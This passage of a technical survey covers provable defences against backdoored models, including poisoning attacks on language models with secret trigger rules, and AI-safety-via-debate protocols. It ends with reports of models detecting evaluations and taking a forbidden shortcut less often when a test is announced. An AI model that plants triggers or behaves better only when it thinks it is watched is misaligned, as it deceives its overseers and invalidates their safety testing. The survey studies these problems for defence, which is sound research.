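Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a query-based mitigator cannot be much faster than learning if it has to work for every population, even if the supplied model is perfect. The argument does not apply to methods that only have to work on uniformly distributed inputs, because a small list of examples is far from uniform.

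Even when the inputs are uniform, the labels must have some structure, such as being nearly linear, that lets a mitigator work out the answer for one input from answers for others. If the correct label of every input were an independent coin toss, the labels the mitigator had already seen would give it no information about the others. It could only store them in a table, and a learner could build an equally good table from random examples.

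### A game with a random trigger

Access to the weights might allow a defender to do more. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender a complete description of the model and assume nothing about the distribution of inputs. Instead, they restrict the attacker's choice of the input that triggers the backdoor. Their game has four steps:

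1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a class F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x\* from this distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f\* from F, which must differ from f at x\* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

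The class is *ε-defendable* with a given confidence if some defender strategy wins with at least that probability, even against an attacker who knows the strategy. The defender has to judge only the input it is given, which is easier than deciding whether the model has a backdoor.

The defense depends on the attacker choosing f before seeing x\*. Suppose F consists of functions that output 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker saw x\* first, it could choose an f that outputs 1 at x\* and an f\* that outputs 1 at some other random point. Whether the defender received f or f\*, it would see a function with one random special point and an unrelated input on which the function outputs 0. No strategy could tell the two cases apart, even though F has a VC dimension of only 1.

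When the attacker follows the rules, the best confidence a defender with unlimited computing power can achieve depends on the VC dimension d and the fraction ε of inputs that the backdoor affects. This confidence is the larger of 1/2 and 1 minus a term of order dε. The defence therefore becomes reliable when the backdoor affects far fewer than one in d inputs.

The winning strategy combines learning with voting. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them with the supplied function, and uses only these examples to predict the label of the input in question. With at least 80% probability, the sample contains no input on which f and f\* differ, so the prediction is the same as if the original function had labeled the sample. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the supplied function's output. According to the proof,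 the strategy fails with probability at most about 15dε, which is 1.5% for d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million.

The defence cannot do much better than this in general. If F contains a function for every possible labelling of d equally likely points, the attacker can change the label of x\* alone and get another member of F that looks just as natural as the original.

### Learnability, decision trees and obfuscation

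The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn F from random examples consistent with some function in F, it can replace the slow method, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The converse is false. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random functions that no efficient algorithm can learn but that is trivial to defend, because any two of its functions differ on about half of all inputs, which leaves the attacker no f\* to choose.

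Decision trees provide a more natural example in which defence is faster than learning, though only for uniformly distributed yes-or-no inputs. The defender counts the questions on an input's path through the tree and raises an alarm if there are too many. If the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the limit is 20 questions, a random input exceeds the limit in the original tree with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%.

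If the trigger stays below the limit in both trees, the two trees together apply at most 38 tests to it. Every input with the same results on these tests also gets different outputs from the two trees, and such inputs make up at least 2⁻³⁸ of the population, or about four in a trillion. If a backdoor affects a smaller share of inputs than this, the trigger must exceed the limit in one of the trees, almost always the backdoored one. The check takes no longer than running the tree once.

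Defences based on a model's internal computation may be harder to find for other kinds of model. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, yet none of its gates behaves unusually on that input. On random inputs, each gate receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time.

For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker can obfuscate the program so that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than a coin toss. A defender with unlimited time would still win, because the altered function differs from the original on only one of 2ⁿ inputs and the VC dimension of the class is polynomial. It is an open question whether shallower circuits, with depth logarithmic in n, are efficiently defendable.

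The two approaches differ most in who chooses what:

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Population and true function | Nature chooses both | The attacker chooses both |
| Input in question | The attacker chooses it | Chance draws it |
| True labels | May contain noise | Match a function in F exactly |
| Access to the model | Queries only | Full description |
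| Fresh correct labels | Some methods use them | None |
| Goal | The same clean answer whatever the seller supplied | Detect whether the output for this input has changed |

Mitigation in the sense of Goldwasser and colleagues is the better fit when a seller wants one particular patient's scan to be misread, because the seller chooses the input. It works only if the data have the right structure. The random-trigger setting fits a seller who has to plant a flaw for whichever patient comes along. The data can then be arbitrary, but the class of models must be simple enough to defend. Neither approach protects against an attacker who controls both the population and the input.

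### Trigger rules taught through labels

In both settings the attacker can supply any accurate model, but in many attacks on language models the attacker only adds *poisoned* examples to the training data. These examples pair inputs that satisfy a secret rule with a malicious response. The rule might concern a certain phrase or writing style. Blocking known triggers doesn't stop an attacker who can invent new ones, so the defender would like to reconstruct the rule itself.

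Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asked whether a rule could be easy for the attacker to plant but infeasible for anyone else to reconstruct. The answer is no, provided that the rule enters the training only through the labels. The proof is short:

1. The attacker's training program receives m labelled examples and produces a model. The backdoor fires on all but a fraction ε of triggers and on at most a fraction ε of other inputs.
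2. A defender who has m labelled examples from the same distribution runs the same program on them. Nothing else in the program depends on the rule, so the defender's copy succeeds as often as the attacker's.
3. To decide whether an input is a trigger, the defender gives it to the copy and observes whether the backdoor fires. This is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

Successful poisoning is therefore a form of learning, so an efficient attacker cannot use labels to plant a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A secret key does not help the attacker, because a defender with full access can read a key in the model's input, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels. The proof uses no hardness assumption, though one may be needed to show that a particular rule is too hard to learn.

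Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, using language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One experiment used lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results modulo 1,024, and counted the list as a trigger if the total was at least 512. In the easy version, all weights but one were zero, so the rule depended on a single secret position. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. Other experiments used three published attacks. The table gives each side's accuracy at distinguishing new triggers from other inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

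| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position (range over four models) | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights (range over four models) | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (average) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (average) | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (average) | 90% | 88% |

With 16 secret weights, the attacker's models reached 82–87% accuracy on their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. They had memorised examples without learning the rule. A rule with only 16 weights is not cryptographically hard to learn, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training fails to learn it.

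Another experiment used triggers that had to contain up to ten particular strings at once. The attacker and defender needed similar numbers of examples to reduce the error to 5%, but the tested sizes were spaced about a factor of three apart, so the experiment could not have detected smaller differences. The defender in these experiments learned to answer "yes" or "no" instead of copying the attacker's program, which makes the agreement more informative than a rerun of the proof.

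### Where the defender gets its examples

The theorem assumes the defender has everything the attacker had except the rule, including examples already correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers. Getting these examples is a separate problem, and it may be the harder one when triggers are rare. If one in a million ordinary requests is a trigger, a log of a million requests contains about one trigger.

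Kaneko tried to obtain the examples from the backdoored model with Piccolo, an existing method that searches for likely triggers. The defender then labelled inputs according to whether the backdoor fired. For triggers of one or two strings, this worked as well as correct labels, but for three to eight strings it took roughly three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs did not reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples.

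The result also does not cover attackers who write a rule directly into the weights, tamper with the random numbers used in training, or optimise the training inputs using a secret key. The known cryptographic backdoors use methods like these. Reconstructing a rule gives the defender a filter for triggers but leaves the backdoor in the model, and it is possible only if the defender already suspects a backdoor and has examples to learn from.

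### Natural-language tasks

Language models meet few of the conditions for provable mitigation. The results of Goldwasser and colleagues assume uniformly distributed inputs, but the inputs to a language model are not uniform, since nearly every random string of characters is meaningless. The results also require a way to work out the answer to one question from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. Such a method exists for sums, but nobody knows of one for summarising a contract or assessing a symptom.

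Asking a model the same question in many different words is not a substitute, because a backdoor that responds to the question's subject would affect every paraphrase, just as an attacker can corrupt every point near x\* under randomised smoothing. Many requests also have several good answers, so an honest model's replies may have no majority. Even for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a message is harmful, current proofs require error rates far below the rate at which people disagree. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and leave open whether common real-world data have a suitable structure.

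The voting defence of Christiano and colleagues requires a simple class of models, though not uniform inputs. If the VC dimension d of a 7-billion-parameter network is about equal to its number of parameters, the bound of 15dε falls below 10% only when the fraction ε of inputs affected by the backdoor is less than about one in a trillion. The general method would also take exponential time. An efficient replacement would have to exploit some special feature of trained networks, since obfuscation rules out one that works for all polynomial-size circuits.

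Kaneko's theorem is closest to practice because it requires no assumption about the structure of language and its conditions fit many published poisoning attacks. It is most useful to a developer who trains a model on data from outsiders and later discovers some of the triggers. A hospital that buys a finished model from an untrusted seller usually cannot tell whether the seller used poisoned labels or changed the weights directly, so it cannot know whether the theorem applies.

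## Proofs about answers that rest on human judgment, 2018–2026

A self-proving model needs a mathematical definition of the right answer, and mitigation needs data with the right structure. Many questions have neither, because the right answer depends on what a competent person would say. Suppose a hospital asks a model whether published research supports a certain treatment. The model reads 10,000 studies, and a specialist would have to judge whether each study's methods are sound, but the hospital can pay for perhaps 100 of these judgments. The rest of the work is ordinary computation, such as searching, selecting and counting.

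The theory models the specialist as an oracle, which the computation can consult but not inspect. The prover claims that the computation outputs "yes" given the specialist's answers, and the verifier must check this while asking the specialist only a few questions.

### Why the usual protocols fail

The sum-check protocol behind IP = PSPACE translates a computation into a polynomial, for example by replacing "x and y" with x·y and "not x" with 1 − x. When x and y are 0 or 1, the polynomial gives the same results as the original computation. But the verifier's last step evaluates the polynomial at random numbers modulo a large prime, so every step of the computation needs a formula that also works for such numbers. A specialist can say whether a study is sound, but nobody can answer that question if numbers like 48,213 replace the bits that encode it.

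A theorem *relativises* if it remains true when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever the oracle is. Researchers had established by 1994 that IP = PSPACE does not relativise, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. In 2025, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover protocol can efficiently verify every computation that uses an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* explains the intuition. Suppose a computation asks 10,000 questions with random yes-or-no answers and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. A prover can reverse the output by lying about a single answer, and a verifier that checks 100 answers at random has a 1% chance of finding the lie.

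### Two competing provers

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using two provers with opposing interests to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The provers are two models that see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and both models learn by playing it many times. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

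In their theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge. For every problem in PSPACE, there is such a judge that reaches the right answer after a debate with polynomially many statements, provided both sides play perfectly. If Alice makes only one statement and Bob none, debate covers the class NP. Each further round of statement and reply extends the range of problems it can solve.

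A short debate can settle a very large question, such as how many primes lie in a range. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose Alice claims 26. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 26. The true counts are 15 and 10, so at least one of Alice's is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after at most seven splits they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number is prime. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, 100 splits are enough.

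This argument uses no polynomials, so it still works if the last step is a question to a specialist. Debate can therefore decide all PSPACE problems relative to every oracle, which a single prover cannot do. However, an honest Alice has to know the correct count, and the best method Irving and colleagues cite for finding it takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers. They describe the comparison with PSPACE as an analogy and do not expect real models to solve all such problems.

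The only experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a simple image classifier as the judge. The classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When two competing programs chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Doubly efficient debate

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras required the honest debater to run in polynomial time, while the dishonest one may still be unlimited. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

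1. Alice carries out the computation and writes down every step, including a prediction of each answer the specialist would give.
2. Bob, who has carried out the same computation, either accepts the record or points to one step as wrong.
3. The verifier checks only that step. If it is an answer from the specialist, the verifier puts the question to the specialist.

An honest Bob can find a mistake if the record contains one, and any mistake a dishonest Bob claims to find in a correct record will fail the check. For a computation of T steps with questions of length l, an honest debater needs time of order T log T and the verifier needs time of order l log T. The number of questions to the specialist is the same for 10,000 studies as for ten million. The theorem needs no hardness assumption.

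The verifier is this fast because it reads only a few places in the record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat this as part of *cross-examination*, which also allows questions to independent copies of each debater. Without cross-examination, Alice states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through the computation, Bob chooses a half to dispute, and they repeat this until one step is left. The specialist's workload is still constant, but the verifier's time grows with the memory the computation uses.

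Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little of a debate the judge has to read. For a circuit with s gates, Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes log₂(s) bits, and three more bits for the values of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with a billion gates, this comes to about 33 bits. For any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. If every bit of the input matters, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. These results count only what the judge reads. The debaters have unlimited computing power, and the debate may be very long.

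### When specialists disagree

So far the specialist always gives the same answer to the same question. In practice, if the hospital asks many specialists whether a study is sound, 75% might say yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also model the oracle as random, with a certain probability of answering "yes" to each question.

Alice then has to state a probability of "yes" at each step. Alice and Bob each contribute a random number between 0 and 1, add the two, and keep the fractional part. The step counts as "yes" if the result is at most Alice's stated probability. The result is uniformly random as long as one of them is honest, so neither can steer the outcome. If Bob objects to a probability, the verifier collects many answers to that question and checks whether the share of yeses is close enough to the probability Alice stated.

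Small errors can still accumulate over many steps. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be *K-Lipschitz*. This means that if the probability of "yes" changes by at most one percentage point for every question, the probability that the computation outputs "yes" changes by less than K points. Two computations with 1,000 questions show how widely K can vary:

- One outputs "yes" only if all 1,000 answers are yes. If every answer is certain to be yes, so is the output. If each is yes with probability 99.9%, the output is yes only 37% of the time. A change of 0.1 points has moved the result by 63 points, so K is at least 630.
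- The other outputs the majority answer, and each answer is yes with probability 75%. The probabilities have to fall by about 25 points before the majority is in doubt, so K is below 4.

The verifier needs on the order of K² answers, and the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, which repetition can raise. Since K can be as large as order T, the protocol saves judgments only if K is much smaller than √T. The constants in the published protocol are also so large that the verifier would need about 20 million answers to the disputed question even for K = 1. This number does not grow with the length of the computation, but it makes the protocol impractical for a hospital with a budget of 100 judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, using a slightly different protocol with different constants.

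The human answers are meant for training. Once the models are in use, nobody asks a specialist, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob objects. During training, the debaters must predict human judgments accurately, since they cannot consult a person at every step. The answer must also have a complete argument of polynomial length that people could in principle check step by step.

### A flaw that neither side can find

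Writing out the whole argument may take too long. In the debate about primes, Alice avoided this by splitting only the claim in dispute. But this shortcut gives a dishonest Alice a way to win. This is known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in experiments with debate.

Suppose x is the product of two large secret primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. A fast test shows that x is not prime but does not reveal a factor. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to √x into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a divisor of x. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but Bob can identify it only by factoring x, which nobody knows how to do quickly on an ordinary computer. If Alice keeps splitting for six levels and Bob guesses at random each time, he reaches the flaw once in a million debates. Because factoring is hard, Alice almost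 always wins, even though both debaters know that her argument is wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Bob only has to say how likely each claim is:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
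3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. The bet pays according to what these probabilities imply for the original claim.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 start again with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
5. At the lowest level, human judgment settles the last bet.

In the example, Bob says that x is certainly not prime and that each interval has a 10% chance of containing the divisor. These statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by betting against the first one. She also cannot tell which interval contains the divisor, so she cannot profit on average from any later bet.

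### What prover–estimator debate requires

The protocol disadvantages honest provers, because Bob can spread doubt over many subclaims. If a claim depends on ten subclaims that are all true, Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His probability for each subclaim is then off by only ten percentage points, but together his estimates imply that the claim is false.

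The theorem therefore requires an honest Alice to use a *ρ-stable* argument, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For a claim that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more stable example, in which two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this majority. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is wrong with certainty, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

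For an argument with d levels, the theorem consists of two parts:

- *Completeness.* If Alice can correctly answer every subclaim and the argument is ρ-stable, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power Bob has.
- *Soundness.* For every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob that limits Alice's average earnings to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions Alice answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as Bob's computing power grows.

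Soundness does not require stability. If an argument is unstable, Alice may lose with a right answer, but she still does not benefit from giving a wrong one. The theorem needs no hardness assumption, but it assumes that Bob can call on Alice's own abilities, so it does not protect against an Alice whose abilities far exceed those available to Bob. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so Alice may still win with a wrong answer to some of them.

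The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed it. The corrected version of July 2026 defines stability by how much each subclaim's probability changes on its own.

Bob's extra computation can be very large. Suppose each claim has five subclaims, there are ten levels, ρ is 2, and η is a tenth of an honest Alice's reward. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on the size of Bob's circuit is then about 7 × 10¹⁵ times the length of the question, even though the complete argument has fewer than ten million claims at its lowest level. The extra computation reduces the number of debates needed for training. Useful feedback appears after about ρ^d debates, here around 1,000, while a Bob who picked subclaims at random would need about ten million.

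The proof also does not provide a practical way to find Bob, because it constructs Bob step by step, and each step uses correct answers that would take exponential time to compute. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that this is probably unavoidable in general. It also says that most real arguments probably contain at least one unstable step. For example, an argument may begin by interpreting the question, and if that interpretation is wrong, later evidence cannot fix the argument.

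### Going back to one prover

In July 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*, by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, argued that debate may rest on unrealistic assumptions: two models with equal abilities and the right incentives, one of them truthful. An honest model may fail to find the mistakes of a much more capable dishonest one, and if both models are dishonest, neither points the mistakes out.

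A single prover cannot handle every computation with an oracle, so Chen, Kalai and Xi looked for kinds it can handle. Their main condition is *ε-robustness*, which means that on every input, the output must stay the same if someone changes up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. If a changed answer leads to different later questions, the oracle's true answers to those questions are used, and only the original change counts toward ε.

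The table applies this definition to four computations that each ask 100 yes-or-no questions.

| Output is "yes" if | Fewest changed answers that can alter the output | 5%-robust? |
|---|---|---|
| Most answers are yes, and at least 60 answers always agree | 10 | Yes |
| All answers are yes | 1 | No |
| The number of yeses is odd | 1 | No |
| Most of 99 answers are yes, where an initial question decides which 99 questions follow | 1 | No |

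The guarantee in the top row is necessary. If the true answers could split 51 to 49, changing a single answer might change the outcome on that input, and the computation would no longer count as robust. In the bottom row, the first question might be whether the patient is a child. A wrong answer replaces all the other questions, and the new ones may have a different majority answer.

Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making computations more robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority. Extra opinions reduce random mistakes, but the number of answers the verifier must check still grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose a treatment plan is safe only if all of its 100 steps are, and 11 specialists judge each step. As few as six of the 1,100 answers, or 0.55%, can change the verdict on one step. Adding specialists to each step lowers that share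 toward 0.5%.

### Spot checks with a hash

The simplest protocol for robust computations is an argument system:

1. The prover runs the computation, lists every question to the specialist with its answer, and sends a short digest of the list, built as a tree of hashes.
2. The prover uses Kilian's argument system to show that it knows a list with this digest for which the computation asks exactly these questions and outputs "yes".
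3. The verifier picks 2/ε places in the list at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the specialist. It rejects if any answer differs.

Suppose the correct output is "no". By robustness, any list that leads to "yes" must contain more than a fraction ε of wrong answers. The spot checks miss all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 14%. For ε = 5%, the specialist answers 40 questions, whether the computation involves 1,000 or a million. Checking about 270 would reduce the chance of missing every wrong answer to below one in a million.

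Both the digest and Kilian's argument in step 2 rely on collision resistance, which stops an efficient prover from changing its list after learning the verifier's choices.

A hospital that only wants to know the majority judgment could also sample studies without a prover. If at least 60% of the judgments always agree, about 65 random judgments identify the majority with 95% confidence, and the protocol only reduces this number to about 30. The protocol is more useful when the computation uses the answers in a complicated way, so that the result is hard to estimate from a small sample.

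### Protocols without a hash

Chen, Kalai and Xi also give interactive proofs in the strict sense. These use an *interactive proof of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of a long string and is required to reject only strings that are far from every valid one. Here the string is the list of questions and answers. If the correct output is "no", robustness guarantees that the true list is far from any list that leads to "yes".

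The verifier cannot read the true list directly, so it asks the prover for the entries it needs. It checks each answer with the specialist and uses a separate doubly efficient proof to confirm that the computation makes those queries. This works if no query depends on an earlier answer.

If later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover can exploit the tolerance for errors. Several slightly different lists of early answers might pass, and each could lead to different later questions, so the prover could choose the most convenient one. To prevent this, the prover must first send a checksum for each group of questions. The checksum is long enough that at most one list close to the reference list can match it. The parties then work backwards from the last group to the first.

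Another protocol does not need robustness but requires the oracle to be a polynomial of low degree over a finite field. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes all the questions and a polynomial F that encodes all the answers. If all the answers are correct, F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u) for every u in the field. If any answer is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at only a few points. The verifier therefore checks one random u, which exposes a false list with overwhelming probability and requires only one oracle query.

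| Kind of computation | Kind of guarantee | Questions the verifier puts to the oracle | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, questions fixed in advance | Proof | Order 1/ε | None |
| ε-robust, with d groups of dependent questions | Proof | Order d/ε, up to logarithms | None |
| ε-robust, any order of questions | Argument | 2/ε | Collision-resistant hashing |
| Any, with a low-degree oracle | Argument | 1 | Short integer solution (SIS) |

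SIS, which like LWE concerns lattices, is the assumption that no efficient algorithm finds a short nonzero vector of integers that a random matrix maps to zero modulo q. The proofs that need no assumption also take the verifier more computing time, which grows with ε times the number of questions. In the argument for robust computations, the verifier's time grows only with 1/ε and the length of the input.

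The low-degree protocol suits databases because a standard method extends any table of stored values to a low-degree polynomial. It does not suit human judges because the verifier would have to ask them about a random point in the field, which is also why the sum-check protocol failed.

In all of these protocols, someone must also be able to write down the computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi leave open how to verify a task that people do not know how to describe as a procedure, and which realistic tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

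### When the specialist is wrong

The theorems on debate and on single provers treat the specialist's answers as correct by definition, so they guarantee the result that the computation would give with those answers, including any mistakes. Suppose most specialists misjudge a certain kind of study and Alice judges it correctly. Bob can point to that step, the specialist will side with him, and Alice will lose. Training would therefore reward Alice for predicting the common mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open in 2023 whether debate can cope with an oracle that is wrong on some questions.

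If specialists are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions, an ε-robust computation gives the same result as it would with perfect answers. But UK AISI notes that human biases are highly correlated between judges and over time, so asking more people may repeat the error. The institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input among the separate requirements for debate, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments.

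*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a different kind of human error, the mistakes a person acting as the verifier may make while carrying out a check. In the paper's model, the claim is true or false regardless of the person's opinion. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it when enough checks have passed.

The theorem assumes two upper bounds for each round. The first is on how often a check can pass a false claim, regardless of what the model says or what happened in earlier rounds. The second is on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Together they give an upper bound on the probability of ever accepting a false claim and a lower bound on the probability of accepting a true one. The theorem requires no hardness assumption and allows a prover with unlimited computing power.

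More checks catch more false claims but also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake. Consider a person who makes a mistake in 2% of checks:

- To check the product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), the person can use a random test that exposes a wrong product at least half the time. After five tests, a wrong product gets through less than 4% of the time. A correct one passes all five about 90% of the time.
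- A conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements, and the person checks a random one each time. If only one requirement is violated, each check has a 5% chance of finding it, so even a person who made no mistakes would need 59 checks to catch it with 95% probability. With the 2% error rate, a correct schedule passes 59 checks only about 30% of the time.

Checking all 20 requirements in order would be better for the schedule. Random checks work well when each has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the claim. Zhang and colleagues also model effort and fatigue, and find conditions under which several small checks are reliable but one large check requiring the same total effort is not. They have not measured these quantities in people, and their experiments used a language model in place of the human verifier.

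*Trust but Verify* relies on measured accuracy because nobody can guarantee how rarely a language model will accept a false claim. In its main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended answers to graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged them. Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without revision, and 84.2% of these were right, about 30 percentage points more than among the rest. With GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it, the share accepted without revision fell to 43%, but 97.6% of those answers were right.

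On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, accepted answers were no more accurate than rejected ones for some weaker pairs of models, and in some cases they were less accurate. The researchers attribute this to verifiers that lacked the knowledge to judge the arguments. A user who saw only the verdicts could not have known that they were no longer informative.

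## Which alignment properties such proofs can cover

An AI system is *aligned* if it acts as people intend it to. No interactive proof has this as its conclusion, because a verifier can check only a precisely stated claim. A hospital that is thinking of giving its staff a language model as an assistant could ask the seller to prove five narrower claims:

| Claim | Formal statement | What a theorem needs |
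|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate on the hospital's patients | Its loss under a known distribution 𝒟 is at most some bound | Random labelled examples from 𝒟 |
| It rarely gives harmful answers | For questions from 𝒟, Pr[harmful answer] ≤ p | Random questions from 𝒟 and an agreed judge of harm |
| This answer is honest | No accepted formula for honesty; for correctness, y is the right answer to x | For correctness, a sound verifier for the task |
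| The model has no hidden trigger | No input of any kind produces a harmful answer | A formal rule for harm and a proof that covers every input |
| It will behave well in new situations | None without a description of those situations | A specification of good behaviour and a model of the world |

PAC verification and the protocols for test scores cover accuracy directly, if the hospital can draw examples from the patients it will use the model on. The same protocols cover harmful answers, but the hospital will want a much lower failure rate. It may accept an assistant that misreads 10% of scans, since doctors look at them too, but not one that recommends a lethal dose for 1% of patients.

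A proof about a single answer can establish that the answer is correct, but not that the model is honest. If a model's internal state represents a drug as dangerous but the model answers that the drug is safe, the answer is dishonest even if the drug really is safe. A theorem about honesty would need a formula for determining a model's beliefs from its weights and internal state. A hospital using the model may not need such a theorem, because a sound verifier protects it from false answers whatever their cause. Where human judgment defines the right answer, debate can offer similar protection.

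Random tests cannot rule out a hidden trigger, because they can miss the inputs an attacker would use to set it off. If the data have the right structure, mitigation can make a trigger harmless without proving that none exists. Otherwise, the model's user needs a mathematical proof about the whole model.

There is no distribution to sample from for situations nobody has seen. As with generated scans, tests on the old questions are informative only if someone can bound how far the new ones differ. The alternative is to reason from a description of the world. One such proposal, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. As Großmann (2026) points out in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, its guarantees depend on the chosen specification and world model, and an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a strong assumption.

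### The cost of rare failures

A model that fails on a fraction p of questions passes all n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ≈ 3/p for small p, since ln 20 ≈ 3. If a model passes all n tests, its failure rate is therefore at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

A bound of 1% on the failure rate takes about 300 tests, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. If a specialist needs a minute to judge each answer, judging three million answers takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A single failure among those answers raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

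Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. An assistant that answers ten million questions a day would still fail about ten times a day. Großmann adds that a failure can spread further if AI systems copy themselves or interact. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, expects society to demand a failure rate of at most one in a billion from high-impact systems. At that rate, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would fail about every 11.6 days, and confirming the rate would take three billion tests.

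A single prover saves the hospital little of this work. Suppose two in a million answers are harmful, so three million tests produce about six, and the seller reports all six as harmless. If the hospital rechecks 1% of the answers, it has a 6% chance of finding any of the six. It would have to judge about 1.2 million answers itself to have a 95% chance. A rival company with an interest in exposing failures would help more, because the hospital would need to judge only the answers the rival objected to.

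Testers can also write questions designed to provoke failures. This finds faults sooner, but if the model passes them all, the result bounds its failure rate only for questions of that kind.

### Models that recognise tests

These calculations assume that test questions and deployment questions come from the same distribution. If a model can distinguish them, it can behave well in testing and badly in deployment, and its test record then gives no information about its failure rate in deployment.

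According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK AI Security Institute announced in December 2026 that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated. Considering this may not change how a model behaves, so any effect on behaviour needs to be measured separately.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment on whether announcing a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task with a forbidden shortcut as bait, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line announcing a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single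 task. If they held more widely, a hospital that tested Fable 5.2 openly would measure a rate of 7% but encounter 34% in use. Running more of the same tests would make the hospital more confident in the 7% figure without making it more accurate.

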